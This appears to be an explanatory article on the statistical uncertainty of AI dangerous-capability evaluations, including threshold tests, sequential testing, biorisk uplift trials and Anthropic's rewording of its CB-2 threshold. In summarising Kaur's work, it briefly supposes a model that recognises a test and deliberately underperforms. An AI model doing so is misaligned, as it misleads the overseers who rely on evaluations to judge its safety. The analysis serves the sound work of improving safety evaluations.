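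Another demonstration ran each GAIA task ten times. On most tasks, models passed every time or failed every time, whereas half of the AgentLens scenario points were unstable. An ordinary binomial model fits all-or-nothing results badly, so Luettgau and colleagues recommend a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate. Because run-to-run stability can differ this much between tests, a developer can't be very confident that another benchmark's run variance applies to its own test. It would be safer to estimate the variance by running a sample of its secret tasks several times.

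They treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, but this rule is unsafe for small tests. If two models each pass 20 of 40 tasks, their intervals coincide, but a comparison based on the two totals would allow a true difference of about 22 percentage points in either direction. To claim equivalence, a developer should set the largest difference it would tolerate in advance and show that the interval for the difference stays within that limit.

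#### When the prior decides the answer

With few groups, the estimated spread between them depends heavily on the prior. The coding and reasoning demonstration has only two groups, and its prior puts most of the probability on a spread below about 0.2 in log-odds. The two estimated pass rates are about 1.8 apart on that scale. Thousands of answers in each group kept the estimates apart despite the prior, but a hazard test has far fewer answers.

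The same prior would make the interval much too narrow in the invented example. A typical spread of 0.1 in log-odds means that pass rates for families near 50% differ by only about 2.5 percentage points, but the ten families in the example had between zero and four passes out of four. The analysis would treat the families as nearly identical and give an interval of about 36% to 64%, almost as if all 40 tasks were independent. A prior that allows large differences would give an interval closer to the 25% to 75% from the clustered calculation. Readers could not tell which prior was used if they knew only that the analysis was "hierarchical Bayesian".

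Luettgau and colleagues respond to the objection that priors are subjective by pointing out that readers can criticize a stated prior, while the assumptions of conventional methods often stay hidden. They recommend using mildly informative priors and checking whether results simulated from the prior alone look plausible. A developer with records from earlier hazard tests can use them to set the spread between families. It should also repeat the analysis with a narrower and a wider prior and publish all three intervals, which it can do without revealing any tasks.

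## Deciding whether a score is above or below a danger threshold

The developer in the invented example treats any model that passes at least 24 of the 40 tasks as having the dangerous capability. The new model passed 20, so a yes-or-no rule would clear it. But a model with a true pass rate of exactly 60% would pass 23 or fewer tasks about 43% of the time, and the same rule would then clear it too.

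### Three verdicts instead of two

A developer can avoid this by allowing three verdicts: above the threshold, below it, or undetermined. The third is for the many scores that neither rule a capability out by showing that it is below the threshold nor rule it in by showing that it is above.

To rule out a true pass rate of 60%, the developer assumes the rate is 60% and calculates the probability of scoring at or below the observed score. If that probability is 5% or less, the developer rejects the assumption. Statisticians call this an exact one-sided test because it uses exact binomial probabilities and counts only low scores as evidence against 60%.

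With 40 independent tasks, a model with a true pass rate of 60% would pass 18 or fewer tasks 3.9% of the time and 19 or fewer 7.4% of the time, so the developer can rule out a 60% rate only if the model passes at most 18. A model at 60% would pass 20 or fewer 13% of the time, so the result in the example is undetermined. It would pass 30 or more only 3.5% of the time, so the developer needs at least 30 passes to rule the capability in. Every score from 19 to 29 is undetermined, including 24, which is exactly on the alarm line.

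A test's power is its chance of reaching a verdict when that verdict is true. The 40-task test has good power only for models far from the threshold:

| True pass rate | Below | Undetermined | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98.5% | 1.5% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 79% | 21% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 32% | 68% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 3.9% | 93% | 3.5% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 69% | 31% |
| 80% | under 0.1% | 16% | 84% |

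A model with a true rate of 50% really is below the threshold, but the developer would be able to clear it only about 32% of the time. A standard approximation gives the number of tasks needed for 80% power, where *p*₀ is the threshold and *p*₁ is the model's true rate:

*n* = ((1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁))²

If the threshold is 60% and the true rate is 50%, the test needs about 150 tasks. If the true rate is 55%, it needs about 600, because halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed.

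A very small test can't support some verdicts, whatever the score. A model with a true success rate of 60% would fail three tasks in a row 6.4% of the time, so at the 5% significance level, a test needs at least four tasks for a complete failure to show that a model's rate is below 60%. It needs at least six for a perfect score to show that the rate is above 60%.

### Tasks are not independent trials

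The binomial calculation treats the tasks as independent draws from a wider range of tasks. If the four tasks in each family have the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, scores vary more than they would if the tasks were independent. A model at 60% would then pass 18 or fewer tasks roughly 10% of the time, more than double the stated risk. To bring the risk back under 5%, the developer would have to lower the cut-off to about 16 passes. The developer would need about 285 tasks, or some 70 families, to reach 80% power against a true rate of 50%.

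The calculation errs in the opposite direction for benchmark accuracy (the model's average on these 40 tasks), because only variation between runs matters. With the run variance assumed earlier, the standard error is 5 points, so the 60% threshold is two standard errors above the model's score of 50%. The developer could fairly conclude that the model averages less than 60% on these 40 tasks, but could not conclude the same about other tasks of the same kind. A report that rules out a threshold should therefore state which tasks the claim covers.

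### Sequential testing

A developer that can add tasks gradually may not need all 150. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) uses a one-sided test like the one above to decide whether a capability is absent. It also derives a version based on the sequential probability ratio test, which lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. According to the abstract, this version keeps the error guarantees of the fixed-size test and, if the model lacks the capability, needs up to 40% fewer trials on average.

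In the example, the tester would keep track of how many times likelier the results are if the true rate is 50% than if it is 60%. Each failed task multiplies this ratio by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, and each pass multiplies it by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. For a 5% risk of clearing a model at 60% and an 80% chance of clearing one at 50%, the tester would use these limits:

- clear the model once the ratio reaches 0.80 / 0.05 = 16
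- stop without clearing it once the ratio falls to 0.20 / 0.95 ≈ 0.21

By the usual approximation, testing a model with a true pass rate of 50% would take about 93 tasks on average instead of 150, or 38% fewer. After twenty passes and twenty failures, the ratio is only 2.3, so the tester would normally have to continue.

The saving is an average, and an unlucky sequence can take more than 150 tasks. The tester must set the limits in advance and present the tasks in random order. If tasks come in families, it is safer to add a whole family at a time and use a model that accounts for correlation within families. A developer that checks the score after every batch and stops when it likes the result will clear dangerous models more than 5% of the time.

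Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published evaluations and conclude that several widely cited findings of no dangerous capability are underpowered for the policy claims that accompany them. The abstract doesn't name these evaluations or give their sizes, so a reader can't check the conclusion from it. But the conclusion is plausible, since even 40 tasks give little power near a threshold.

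### When the model fails every task

A score of zero looks decisive, but it still leaves some uncertainty about the true rate. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a model would fail all *n* tasks 5% of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 0 successes in 40 trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true success rate is 7.2%. The limit of about 9% given earlier came from a two-sided interval. The approximation 3/*n* gives 7.5%. Ruling out a true rate of 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 independent trials without a success, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

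A low success rate can matter a lot if an attacker can retry. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 299 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The tester therefore needs about as many trials to rule out a 1% success rate as the attacker needs to benefit from it.

As with average scores, repeated runs can't replace new tasks. Running each of the 40 tasks eight times still leaves the upper bound on the share of tasks the model can solve at about 7%. The resulting 320 attempts would be enough to rule out 1% only if each used a different task.

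#### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a result without a single failure should shift belief about a model's safety. Her subject is how often a model produces harmful output, but the same reasoning applies to rare successes at a dangerous task. She compares an unsafe model, which produces harm at rate *p*, with an acceptable one that does so half as often. A clean result over *n* trials multiplies the odds that the model is the unsafe one by:

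((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))ⁿ

Suppose a developer starts out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely. The table applies Kaur's formula to a 40-task test and to a 520-prompt benchmark, the same size as the well-known public set AdvBench.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Probability of unsafe after 40 clean trials | After 520 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 47% | 21% |
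| 0.1% | 49.5% | 44% |
| 0.01% | almost 50% | 49% |

When harm is rare, even an unsafe model will usually cause none during a test, so a clean result is weak evidence of safety. Kaur calculates that, below a harm rate of about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 clean trials could not halve the odds that the model is unsafe. For harms this rare, she recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

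Kaur also defends benchmarks against critics who call them nearly worthless. She finds that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result over 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. But the unsafe model would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is also evidence for the safer model, as Kaur notes. If the question is whether a model can do something at all, a single success that testers can reproduce is far stronger evidence than any number of failures.

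Expert red teaming can do better than a fixed set of prompts if it separates dangerous models from safe ones. In Kaur's example, a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so one failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns together cut the odds by a factor of less than eight. Testers can measure the success rate against dangerous models with a positive control, a model known to have the capability. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed with them.

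The campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because an expert bases each prompt on the previous reply. Kaur finds a similar counting problem in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful, so readers can't tell from the card how often a user would receive a harmful response.

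Kaur acknowledges that her mathematics dates from 1983 and that her harm rates are assumptions, since few developers have published any. She says she also invented the success rates for red-team campaigns to illustrate the method. The success rate against safe models is especially hard to measure because testers need a model they already know is safe. She adds that if a model recognises a test and deliberately does worse, a clean result is less informative than the formula implies.

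### Setting the burden of proof

The 5% limit is only a convention. Kaur shows how to replace it with a limit based on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model is *L* times as bad as a needless delay, the developer should clear a model only when the odds of danger are at most 1 to *L*.

In the invented example, a developer that initially considers every pass rate equally likely would calculate a 9.7% probability that the true rate is 60% or more. Those odds are about 1 to 9, so the developer should clear the model only if missing a danger is less than about nine times as bad as a false alarm. If missing a danger is 100 times as bad, the developer could clear the model only if it passed at most 16 tasks. Even 18 passes, which satisfies the 5% test, would justify clearance only if missing a danger is at most about 36 times as bad.

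Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a biological weapon, so the ratio will always be open to dispute. It is still more informative than an unexplained 5%, because a critic can say which estimate in the ratio looks wrong. A developer that prefers a simpler rule can report a one-sided upper bound, which is about 64% for a score of 20 out of 40, and clear a model only if that bound is below the threshold.

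#### Safety margins

An upper bound applies only to the prompts, tools and time that the testers used. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on capability because testers have no principled way to show that they have got the best performance from a model. Later training or better supporting software might let the model pass tasks it failed. They add that, for misuse, testers only need to consider what people could get from the model, which may be less than its full potential.

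The concern applies to current tests. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the human participants in the RNA design task had two to ten times as many resources as the model, based on their wages and the price of the model's token allowance. It recommends giving the model more computing power or showing how its score changes with computing power.

A developer can allow for such gains by ruling out a lower rate than the one it fears. If better prompts and tools might add 10 points, it should rule out 50% instead of 60%, which requires at most 14 passes out of 40. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, accepts dangerous-capability tests as a conservative argument only when the developer shows a large margin of safety. It notes that even for GPT-2, a weak early language model, it is hard to rule out that later modifications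 will make a system dangerous.

The margin also has to cover progress between tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that developers can't run evaluations constantly, so a model may cross a threshold between two of them. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats the highest level of danger that testers find as a lower bound on the true level, and models how much further AI will have progressed by the time a test detects the crossing.

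Choosing the size of the margin is harder than arguing for one. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. According to the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026), some of the company's evaluations in one area were not designed to establish that buffer, and its methods could not predict buffers with confidence. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the number with informal estimates of how further progress would affect the results. That was more honest than keeping an unsupported figure, but it removed a requirement that outsiders could check.

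#### Several tests at once

Suppose a developer tests ten separate capabilities on a model that is exactly at the threshold for each. If each test has a 5% risk of error and the results are independent, the developer has a 40% chance of wrongly ruling out at least one capability. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests of 40 tasks each, that lowers the cut-off for ruling out a capability from 18 passes to 15. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive this correction for capability tests, and another based on the less strict Simes method.

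The correction is appropriate if the developer publishes ten separate claims that a dangerous capability is absent, but unnecessary if the developer will release the model only when all ten tests rule out danger. In that case, a model with one dangerous capability could be released only if the test for that capability missed it, and the risk of that is at most 5% even without the correction.

Running more tests also makes false alarms more frequent if the developer acts whenever any score crosses its threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.77 and 0.89 on the two virology tasks for which Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Whether this pair of scores counts as an alarm depends on the rule for combining them. The split result didn't affect Anthropic's choice of safeguards, because it already applied strict ones to models with similar capabilities. A developer without such safeguards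 would need to choose the rule before seeing the scores.

#### Precaution and alarms raised by noise

If a score is undetermined, someone has to decide whether to treat the model as dangerous. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security and so make the use of a biological weapon more likely. A needless restriction is also easier to reverse than a release that turns out to be dangerous, particularly if the developer has published the model's weights.

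Another argument for treating undetermined models as dangerous is that it gives developers a reason to pay for more tasks and graders. If they may instead treat every model as safe until a test proves otherwise, they benefit from a small test, because it will rarely be conclusive.

The case against a precautionary rule is that the test's imprecision, rather than the model's capability, would cause many of these alarms. Under a fully precautionary rule, the developer in the example would restrict a model with a true rate of 50% about 68% of the time. Restrictions can block harmless work by biologists and security researchers. Repeated false alarms may also lead staff to ignore the next alarm or managers to raise the threshold.

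Both objections weaken if more burdensome responses require stronger evidence. An undetermined score seems enough to justify measures that are light and easy to undo, such as more monitoring, limited access or another round of testing. Cancelling a release should usually take stronger evidence, unless the possible harm is extreme. In either case, the developer should state that it acted on an undetermined result, so that nobody later cites the restriction as proof that the model was dangerous.

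### Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

In May 2025, Anthropic activated the protections it calls ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, but it could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), these protections include software filters that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass the filters, and security measures for the model's weights. Anthropic released the model with these protections and continued to study whether it had crossed the threshold.

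OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. A system meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological risk if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it treated the system as High as a precaution and activated the safeguards for that level.

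In both cases, the developer treated an undetermined result as if the model were above the threshold. Anthropic has handled CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, differently. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It judged the same of Claude Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards for the public version. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably did not cross the threshold, but wanted third parties to check.

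Without a stated probability, readers can't tell whether "not crossed" means Anthropic had ruled the capability out or only thought a crossing less likely than not. *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk*, from gentic.news, argues that such verdicts are biased towards "not crossed" because the capability is hard to measure, and suggests intermediate warning levels. A published "undetermined" verdict would serve much the same purpose. The label had less practical effect than it might appear to, because Anthropic deployed protective measures in response to both its chemical and biological thresholds.

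In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5, so this extra work no longer depended on deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold.

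### Fixing the line before seeing the results

All the error rates above assume that the threshold doesn't depend on the score. The upper bound for 20 of 40 is about 64%, so a developer that raised its threshold from 60% to 65% after seeing the result could clear a model that had been undetermined. The new test would still seem sound, because a model with a true rate of 65% would score 20 or lower only 3.6% of the time. Readers therefore need to know which threshold the developer had chosen beforehand. Kaur recommends that developers publicly register their harm categories, the smallest rate they want to detect and their decision rule before testing.

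*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security capabilities of AI models, defines a model's capability level as the difficulty at which its success rate falls to a predefined value, such as 10%. Testers find this point by grouping tasks by difficulty and plotting the success rate at each level. Irregular recommends several runs but gives no uncertainty intervals, and each level may contain few tasks. One pass in ten independent tasks is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.5% to 39%, so a predefined cutoff prevents manipulation but doesn't make the result precise.

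#### The rewording of Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold

Many thresholds are defined in words, and rewording one can move it just as changing a number would. Anthropic changed its description of the CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has the earlier wording, and the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 prints the old and new versions side by side.

| | Earlier wording | Wording from 26 May 2026 |
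|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Significantly helps threat actors | Functionally substitutes for scarce human expertise |
| Typical user | Moderately resourced team backed by experts | Well-resourced team that would otherwise need one of perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists |
| Possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Point of comparison | None stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

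In the card, Anthropic says the change clarifies what it had always intended. It says its earlier arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. In the policy's change log, Anthropic gives a slightly different reason, that it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern".

*Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a critical commentary, argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and therefore weakens the policy. It says a lack of world-leading specialists may not be the only obstacle to a new weapon, so a model could be dangerous in ways that no longer count. This objection is strong for the type of help, since a model can help a team significantly without replacing a leading expert. But the new threshold requires less damage than the old one, because it covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19, while the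 old one required damage far beyond that.

The change soon mattered for Mythos 5. Anthropic said in the model's card that, without safeguards, it could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, but judged that it did not meet CB-2. Anthropic drew the same distinction for its models more generally in its August 2026 risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. "Significant uplift" is close to the old phrase "significantly help". The old threshold also required greater damage, so Mythos 5 might still not have crossed it, but the case that it had would have been much stronger.

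The new wording also affected how much Anthropic could infer from earlier tests. Its chemical and biological tests of Claude Opus 4.8 were all automated, partly because it had already judged that the more capable Mythos Preview did not cross CB-2. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* questions whether that was enough after the threshold changed, and points to two tests where Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on some measure. Anthropic says the old arguments still hold, which partly answers this objection, but a fresh assessment against the new wording would have been more convincing.

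Developers have good reasons to keep thresholds flexible. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations because they could miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger required. It also now bases its case for safety on all the available evidence, which no single cut-off can replace. A developer can keep this flexibility and still set cut-offs in advance for the tests it plans. It can let tests added later raise an alarm but not cancel one. When it rewrites a threshold, it can publish separate verdicts under the old and new wording for every current model and the next one it releases.

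## Comparing with people when the human sample is also small

The alarm line in the invented example has so far been a fixed number, but many real thresholds depend on how well people perform. A developer might act when a model does as well as experts, or when people with its help do several times better than people with only the internet. The position of the line then depends on which handful of people were tested.

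### Comparing a model with experts

Suppose the developer chose 60% because eight experts had averaged 60% on the test, with an SD of 15 points between them. The standard error of their average is 15 / √8, or about 5.3 points. The model's score of 50% has a standard error of 7.9 points if the tasks are independent. When the errors in two averages are unrelated, their variances add up:

standard error of the difference = √(7.9² + 5.3²) ≈ 9.5 points

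The model is 10 points behind the experts, with a 95% interval from 29 points behind to 9 points ahead. That interval is about 37 points wide, but would have been 31 points wide if the developer had treated the experts' average as exact.

If the model and the experts attempted the same tasks, the developer can compare them task by task, which usually narrows the interval around the difference in their scores. If the experts attempted only some of the tasks, the model's score should come from those tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes such a score for a bioinformatics test. Experts averaged 62.3% on a subset of the tasks, while the model scored 73.2% on that subset and 73.7% on the whole test. The card omits the number of experts, so readers can't calculate an interval for the difference.

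Comparing a model with the best experts takes more people than comparing it with the average expert. Anthropic's RNA design task has results from 57 people, a large sample for hazard testing. But if a developer wanted to know whether a model matched the top tenth of such specialists, the score the model had to beat could be anywhere from the second-best to the eleventh-best of the 57.

A threshold based on experts' performance may also be set well above equality with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes 33 questions about biological weapons, with a threshold of matching or beating experts on more than 80% of them. Each model beat the experts on 17. The Wilson interval for 17 of 33 is 35% to 67%, so both models were clearly below the threshold, even though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. But a model exactly as good as the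 experts would also beat them on about half the questions, so the result doesn't show that either model knew less than the experts.

### Why ratios are unstable when the baseline is low

"Several times better than with the internet alone" is a ratio, and the width of its interval depends on how large each error is relative to its average:

standard error of the log ratio = √((SE₁ / average₁)² + (SE₂ / average₂)²)

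Here SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two groups' averages. The formula uses logarithms because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no fixed upper limit. To get a 95% interval, the tester multiplies the standard error of the log ratio by 1.96 and takes the exponential, then divides the ratio by the result to get the lower limit and multiplies the ratio by it to get the upper limit.

Suppose the averages with and without a model's help each have a standard error of 4 points. If the model's help raises the average from 25% to 50%, the ratio is 2, with an interval from 1.4 to 2.8. If it raises the average from 5% to 10%, the ratio is still 2, but the interval is 0.3 to 12. The second interval is wider because an error of 4 points is four-fifths of a 5% baseline but only about a sixth of a 25% baseline.

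A higher baseline makes the ratio more stable but limits how large it can be. If the group without the model averages 25%, even perfect scores in the other group would give a ratio of only 4.

### The planning trial for Claude Opus 4

Both problems affected Anthropic's 2025 trial of bioweapon planning, in which Deloitte used a rubric to mark plans from groups of 8 to 10 people. Anthropic reported these averages:

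| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only (control) | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, just below the lower threshold.

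Readers need to know what "±" means to calculate an interval, but the card doesn't explain it alongside the results. It could be the standard deviation (SD) between participants or a 95% margin of error for the average. It is unlikely to be a standard error, because the SD for nine people would then be 39 points. With an average of 25%, an SD that large would require nearly all of them to score either 0 or 100%.

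If "±" is the SD and each group had nine people, the standard error of the control average is 13 / √9, or 4.3 points. The log ratio for Claude Opus 4 then has a standard error of 0.19. With groups this small, the 95% interval needs a multiplier of about 2.2 instead of 1.96. If "±" is a 95% margin, the margins can replace the standard errors in the formula, and the result needs no multiplier.

| Meaning of "±" | 95% interval for Claude Opus 4 | 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4 |
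|---|---|---|
| SD between participants | 1.7 to 3.8 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| 95% margin of error | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |

Under both readings, the interval for Claude Opus 4 extends well above 2.8, so the trial could not show that the model was below the lower line. This supports Anthropic's precautionary treatment of the model. For Claude Sonnet 4, the trial rules out a ratio of 2.8 if "±" is the SD, but not if it is a margin of error. Anthropic could have resolved this ambiguity by defining "±" in the card.

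There is much less doubt that Claude Opus 4 helped people score higher on the rubric. If "±" is the SD, the interval for the 38-point gain is about 25 to 51 points. The two Claude groups differed by 21 points, with an interval of about 9 to 33. An unusually weak control group would have inflated both ratios, but it wouldn't affect this difference, which is calculated without the control group.

#### A threshold above the maximum score

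Neither interval for Claude Opus 4 includes 5, but this isn't evidence that the model was safely below the upper threshold. Epoch AI objected that the threshold was impossible to reach, because five times the control group's 25% is 125%. Anthropic's alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, would also be impossible to reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, because the average score would have to be 105%.

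Anthropic could reply that the factor of 5 came from an analysis of real-world risk, where the chance of success without a model may be so small that it could easily rise fivefold. It says that written plans are a much weaker proxy for real attacks and that it used a similar threshold for them to be conservative. The upper threshold had the opposite effect, because the trial's result could not have reached it however much the model helped.

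The control group's average also determined whether the ratio could reach the alarm threshold of 5. With nine people and an SD of 13 points, the 95% interval for that average is about 15% to 35%. At 15%, the group with Claude would reach the threshold by averaging 75%, but at 35%, even perfect scores would give a ratio of only 2.9, barely above the line for acceptable risk.

The ratio also depends on how strictly the plans are graded. If Deloitte had given every plan five points fewer, the difference would still be 38 points, but the ratio would be 58 / 20, or 2.9 instead of 2.5. That would have put Claude Opus 4 above the lower threshold. A developer could avoid this problem by setting its thresholds as differences in points, or as a score that the assisted group must reach.

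A ratio of rubric scores also does not measure how much the model increased the chance of producing a plan that would work. The trial provides no direct estimate of that increase, because every participant's plan contained critical failures.

### A laboratory trial with very few successes

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help novices do practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five tasks with low-risk materials, three of which formed the core sequence of a virology workflow.

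Four people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models may have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If one of the five successes without models had occurred in the group with models instead, the ratio would have been 1.23.

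Hong and colleagues used the Koopman method, which is more accurate than the log formula when successes are rare. The interval is so wide because the relative error of a rare outcome's rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of successes. Four successes therefore give an error of about 50%, however many people failed. The difference in completion rates has a narrower interval of about −10 to +7 percentage points (by Newcombe's method, which combines two Wilson intervals). The upper end, seven extra successes for every hundred people who try, could still matter greatly if the task were dangerous.

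#### How many people the trial needed

Hong and colleagues designed their trial expecting completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The actual rates were much lower, and the researchers calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

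The number of people needed in each group for 80% power, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a doubling from 6% to 12% requires about 350 people per group (7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.1056) / 0.06²). A one-sided test, which Hong and colleagues used, would need about 280. Detecting a doubling from 20% to 40% takes about 80 per group, while a doubling from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300. Eight weeks of laboratory work for thousands of novices is hardly feasible, so trials of very difficult tasks need a measure of partial progress.

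#### What partial progress adds

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to all five tasks. They estimated that access to an AI model multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so access might also lower the success rate. They put the probability that it helps at all at 85.5%. This estimate is more informative than comparing four successes with five, but it comes from only five tasks and an analysis chosen after the trial.

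For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the completion rate was also higher among participants with models. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps aren't independent, and someone who fails early also misses the later ones. When Hong and colleagues analysed how far each person got, the probability that models helped ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with models and 55.3% without them (*p* = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without them (*p* = 0.025). The difference is therefore significant at the 0.05 level only when the analysis is limited to these regular attendees. Analyzing everyone is safer, because having a model may affect who keeps attending.

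The trial makes a very large benefit on a typical task unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, but it can't distinguish no benefit from a doubling. Neither the finding of no significant difference nor the factor of 1.42 is therefore enough to justify reassurance or alarm. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The participants had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis.

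A computer-based trial from the same month found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices on eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The lower end of that interval meets the upper end of Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical laboratory task, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. However, Zhang measured accuracy at a computer, while Hong and colleagues measured success at a laboratory bench.

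Zhang also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. An uplift trial can therefore understate how much a model could help someone who knows how to use it or simply follows its answer.

### Did Claude Opus 4.6 help less than Claude Opus 4.5?

Anthropic has repeatedly run a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training write a full laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders check for 18 critical failures, each of which would make the protocol fail. The averages for three models suggest that progress briefly went backwards:

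| Model | Participants | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 days | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 days | 4.3 |

The text of the cards doesn't give standard deviations, but we can estimate a minimum for Claude Opus 4.6 because Anthropic reports that the best protocol written with that model had two critical failures. If one of ten people had two failures and the average was 6.6, the other nine averaged 7.1. Even if those nine had nearly identical results, the standard deviation would be about 1.6, and the standard error of the average would be at least 0.5.

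The difference of one failure between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore less than two standard errors, even if everyone in the Opus 4.5 group had the same number of failures. With groups of ten, that isn't significant at the 5% level. If both groups had a more realistic SD of 2, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.9 to +2.9 failures. The apparent reversal could easily be chance. The Opus 4.6 group also had one day less, but Anthropic says both groups had 16 hours in total, so the extra day would have added time to reflect, not working time.

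The improvement from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview is better supported. With an SD of 2, the difference of 2.3 failures has an interval of about 0.5 to 4.1. The difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5 is 1.3 failures, and its interval would include zero.

The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 also changed between cards. Anthropic first reported 5.8 failures and an average score of 0.668. Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gave 5.6 failures and a score of 0.61, without explaining the change alongside the results. The marks given to the same group can therefore change too, in this case by about 0.06, possibly because of regrading.

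#### The thresholds for the protocol trial

Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic registered two thresholds, either of which would be an important sign of growing capability: an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, or a score more than twice the control group's. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1.97 times the control score. If scores varied as much as in the planning trial, which had a standard deviation of 13 points, the interval for that ratio would be about 1.5 to 2.6, so the trial could not show whether the true ratio was above two.

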